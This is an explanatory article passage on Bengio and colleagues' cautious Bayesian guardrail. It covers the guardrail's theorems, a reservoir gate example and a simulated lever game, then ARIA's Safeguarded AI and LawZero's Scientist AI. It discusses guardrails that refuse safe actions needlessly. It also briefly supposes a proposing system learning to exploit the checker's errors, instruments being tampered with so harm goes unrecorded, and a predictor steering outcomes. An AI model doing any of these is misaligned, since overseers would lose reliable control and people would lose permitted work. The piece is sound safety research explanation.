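The mathematics assumes a possibly infinite list of hypotheses that includes the true one, with a prior above zero. The true hypothesis generates the data, and each hypothesis assigns every action a probability of harm. An "oracle" supplies the posterior.

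They start with independent data, where each observation is a fresh draw from the same source, and assume that no two hypotheses make identical predictions about the data. The posterior of the true hypothesis then tends to 1, and after some number of observations, N, it stays ahead of all the others. The rule is to find the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior and harm probability, and to reject the action if that hypothesis puts the probability of harm above the limit. It works because

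1. after N observations, no hypothesis has a higher posterior than the true one,
2. the chosen hypothesis has the largest product, so its product is at least the true hypothesis's, and
3. since its posterior is no higher, its harm probability must be at least as high.

The theorem does not specify how large N is. Suppose a coin is fair and a rival hypothesis is that it lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Starting from equal priors, it takes about 340 tosses on average for the odds to favour the true hypothesis by a thousand to one. If the rival hypothesis is 51 per cent, it takes about 35,000.

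The rule can also fail if two hypotheses predict the same data but give different probabilities of harm. Suppose the true one has a posterior of 0.01 and predicts a 90 per cent chance of harm from an untried action, while the other has a posterior of 0.99 and predicts 5 per cent. The products are 0.009 and 0.0495, so the rule selects the second hypothesis and gives a risk of 5 per cent. More data of the same kind would not correct this error.

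### When actions affect the data

An AI system's actions influence what it sees next, so its data are not independent. The true hypothesis may then never become the most probable, but its posterior is unlikely to fall far below its prior. For any δ, the chance that its posterior ever drops below δ times its prior is at most δ. If its prior is 0.25, for example, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that its posterior never falls below 0.0125. The proof applies the inequality from the tank example to 1 divided by the true hypothesis's posterior, which does not rise on average.

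This leads to two limits on harm. The weaker one, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ, is the largest product of posterior and harm probability, divided by δ times the true hypothesis's prior. By this limit, the simple test that Bengio proposed earlier can guarantee little. In the pesticide example, that test rejected any action with a product above 0.01. If the true hypothesis has a prior of 0.1 and δ is 0.05, a product of 0.01 gives a limit of 0.01/0.005 = 2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. To guarantee a risk below 1 per cent, the threshold would have to be 0.00005.

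The stronger limit is the highest harm probability within a selected set of hypotheses. To select the set, the rule ranks all hypotheses from highest to lowest posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the running total, including its own posterior. If α is below δ times the true hypothesis's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the set contains the true hypothesis at all times.

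### Opening a gate

Suppose an AI system that manages a reservoir proposes to open a gate. The operators accept at most a 2 per cent chance of a flood. Four hypotheses about the river started with equal priors of 0.25, and the data have led to these posteriors:

| Hypothesis | Posterior | Fraction of running total | Chance of a flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.1% |
| B | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.4% |
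| C | 0.08 | 0.08 | 3% |
| D | 0.02 | 0.02 | 60% |

The decision depends on α:

| α | Hypotheses kept | Limit on the chance of a flood | Decision | Probability that the limits hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A, B | 0.4% | Open | at least 60% |
| 0.05 | A, B, C | 3% | Refuse | at least 80% |
| 0.01 | A, B, C, D | 60% | Refuse | at least 96% |

The last column is 1 − α/0.25. It covers every decision the system ever makes, and is calculated before any data arrive.

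The strictest setting offers the best guarantee, but there is a 90 per cent chance that it refuses needlessly, because the gate is safe enough to open under A or B. The flood risk averaged over all four hypotheses is 1.6 per cent, which would pass. The rule does not weigh the harm of a flood against the harm of keeping the gate shut. At the average risk, refusing is worthwhile only if a flood would be more than about 63 times as harmful.

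It can also get stuck if another hypothesis agrees with A about everything so far but predicts a flood the next time the gate opens. No past data can count against that hypothesis relative to A, and the rule forbids opening the gate, which is the only way to get data that could. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest letting the system learn from a mentor who demonstrates safe actions.

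The problem is worse if the hypotheses are computer programs of any length, as Bengio proposed. If a program L bits long has a prior of 2 to the power of −L, a true hypothesis only 100 bits long, about a dozen characters of text, has a prior of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. For a 95 per cent guarantee, α must then be below 4 × 10⁻³², so a single hypothesis that predicts disaster could block an action even if its posterior were one in 10³¹.

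### Ten levers and an explosion

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated game with ten levers. Each lever has or lacks each of ten features. A hidden list determines which features are worth a point, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 hypotheses about the list, with equal priors. Pulling a lever gives a reward equal to its points plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The player favours levers that seem to give high rewards, and learns about the hidden list from each reward.

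If a payment exceeds a certain level, the machine explodes and the game ends. The researchers set that level at roughly the average payment of the best lever, so the most profitable levers are also the most dangerous. They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 pulls with each of four kinds of guardrail:

- One knew the true hypothesis, so it could use the exact probability of an explosion.
- One averaged that probability over the posterior.
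- One used the rule for independent data, although these data were not independent.
- One used the rule for dependent data, with various values of α.

With a strict limit on the risk per pull, the guardrail that was given the truth allowed almost no explosions. When the limit was 10 per cent, explosions were common even with that guardrail. Twenty-five pulls at 10 per cent each give a 93 per cent chance of at least one explosion, so a limit on the risk of each action is a poor substitute for a limit on the risk of the whole run.

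Averaging over the posterior prevented explosions when the limit was strict but allowed frequent explosions when it was looser, and the player generally earned less than with the guardrail that knew the truth. The rule for dependent data refused almost everything when α was close to 0, so there were few explosions and little reward. It refused little when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. Values in between gave results similar to those from averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The rule for independent data was about as cautious as the rule for dependent data with a low α.

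The theorem guarantees nothing here unless α is below 1/1,024. At larger values of α, the limits held in practice far more often than the theorem guarantees, but this good overall record came from the less dangerous actions. When α was large, the rule usually underestimated the risk of actions with a true 50 per cent chance of an explosion.

The experiment also avoids the hardest parts of the problem. It has 1,024 hypotheses, few enough for a computer to calculate the posterior exactly, and the true hypothesis is always one of them.

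### What the checker has to take on trust

In the reservoir example, a conventional checker could confirm that the posteriors follow from the priors and the data. It could also confirm the ranking, the highest flood probability among the hypotheses kept, and the comparison with the 2 per cent limit. For a longer list of hypotheses, it would need a certificate covering those that nobody examined individually. The theorems are ordinary mathematics, which someone could formalize in Lean.

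No checker could confirm from the same material that the true hypothesis is on the list. Leaving it out is called model misspecification, and Bengio and colleagues use a fair coin to show how serious the resulting error can be. The only hypotheses with any prior probability say that the coin lands heads 60 per cent or 40 per cent of the time. After 1,000 tosses, a typical surplus of 32 heads or tails produces odds of more than 400,000 to one in favour of one of these false hypotheses. As the tosses continue, the posterior swings between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other infinitely often, even though every calculation is correct.

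In less symmetrical cases, the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis that predicts the data best. That may be good enough for ordinary forecasts, but a hypothesis can predict everyday data very well and still be wrong about a rare disaster.

Even if the true hypothesis is on the list, someone has to set a lower limit on its prior to choose α. In the reservoir example, the equal priors provided that limit. If the true hypothesis had started with a prior of 0.001, even the strictest setting in the table would have given no guarantee.

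The checker also has to assume that the data are genuine. Bengio and colleagues consider two hypotheses that differ only in whether harm means all harm that occurs or only harm that the system's instruments record. The two make the same predictions as long as the instruments work. If someone tampers with the instruments, the data will favour the second hypothesis. However, a small enough α very probably keeps both hypotheses under consideration until the first failure. If tampering itself is harmful under the first hypothesis, the rule can block the first attempt.

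That protection depends on the definition of harm. Even if the hypotheses cover many interpretations of harm, as Bengio proposes, they must include the one people intended, and only people can judge whether they do.

### Where would the oracle come from?

Many readers will object that obtaining the oracle is the hard part. Given a reliable posterior over everything that might matter and reliable probabilities of harm, a cautious decision rule is easy to add. One of the paper's co-authors agrees, and describes the aim as a safety case that includes proofs, which is weaker than a formal proof of safety.

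Bengio and colleagues propose amortized inference, which they think recent work on causal structures and language models makes plausible. They note that finding the set of hypotheses to keep is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. They also leave open how to correct for a network's errors and how to stop the system that proposes actions from learning to exploit them. The theorems assume the exact posterior, so they guarantee nothing if the network misses a mode.

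The paper proves that caution works if the oracle exists. This result is useful because it identifies the quantities a real system would need to estimate, but it is not evidence that anyone can build such a system.

### Safeguarded AI changes direction

The largest public attempt to apply the framework is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed it to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine teams that were to develop methods for quantitative guarantees.

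In November 2025 Dalrymple cancelled a planned competition to choose a team to develop specialized AI for the programme. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he said that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. The £18 million set aside for that work went to tools for modelling and proof instead.

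ARIA later dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems, though the first-round projects continue. The team on one of these interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says events have disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds in the May 2026 plan that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

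The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. It has committed £22 million to eight projects that will test whether AI can help produce proofs for widely used software and hardware, including code on millions of Android devices. The tools are still meant to eventually handle uncertain physical systems, with specifications such as an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing.

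ARIA attributes this shift to the speed of AI progress and the politics of adopting gatekeepers, so it is not evidence that the framework is wrong. But it moves the effort towards problems where the world model is simplest and proofs have already worked. Ammann's main precedent is HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA. Its verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, one of them a helicopter with people on board. Those proofs were about software and did not include an estimate of the probability that a flight would harm anyone.

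### Scientist AI

Bengio's organization, LawZero, is developing Scientist AI. LawZero's *Research* describes it as an intelligent system that makes predictions but has no goals or preferences about what happens. It would have two main parts, a generator and a neutral estimator that checks the generator. LawZero plans to prepare the training data so that the system can distinguish facts from people's claims. It also plans to give the system no feedback about the consequences of its predictions, because the system might learn to steer those consequences.

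LawZero expects Scientist AI to serve as a guardrail for other AI systems, the same role the oracle has in the 2024 paper. The estimator may be a neural network, as Bengio's plans for amortized inference suggest. If so, it would not be a conventional checker, and its probabilities would need the same tests as any other approximate posterior.

The system is still under construction. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA to help train and evaluate the system's core components at scale.
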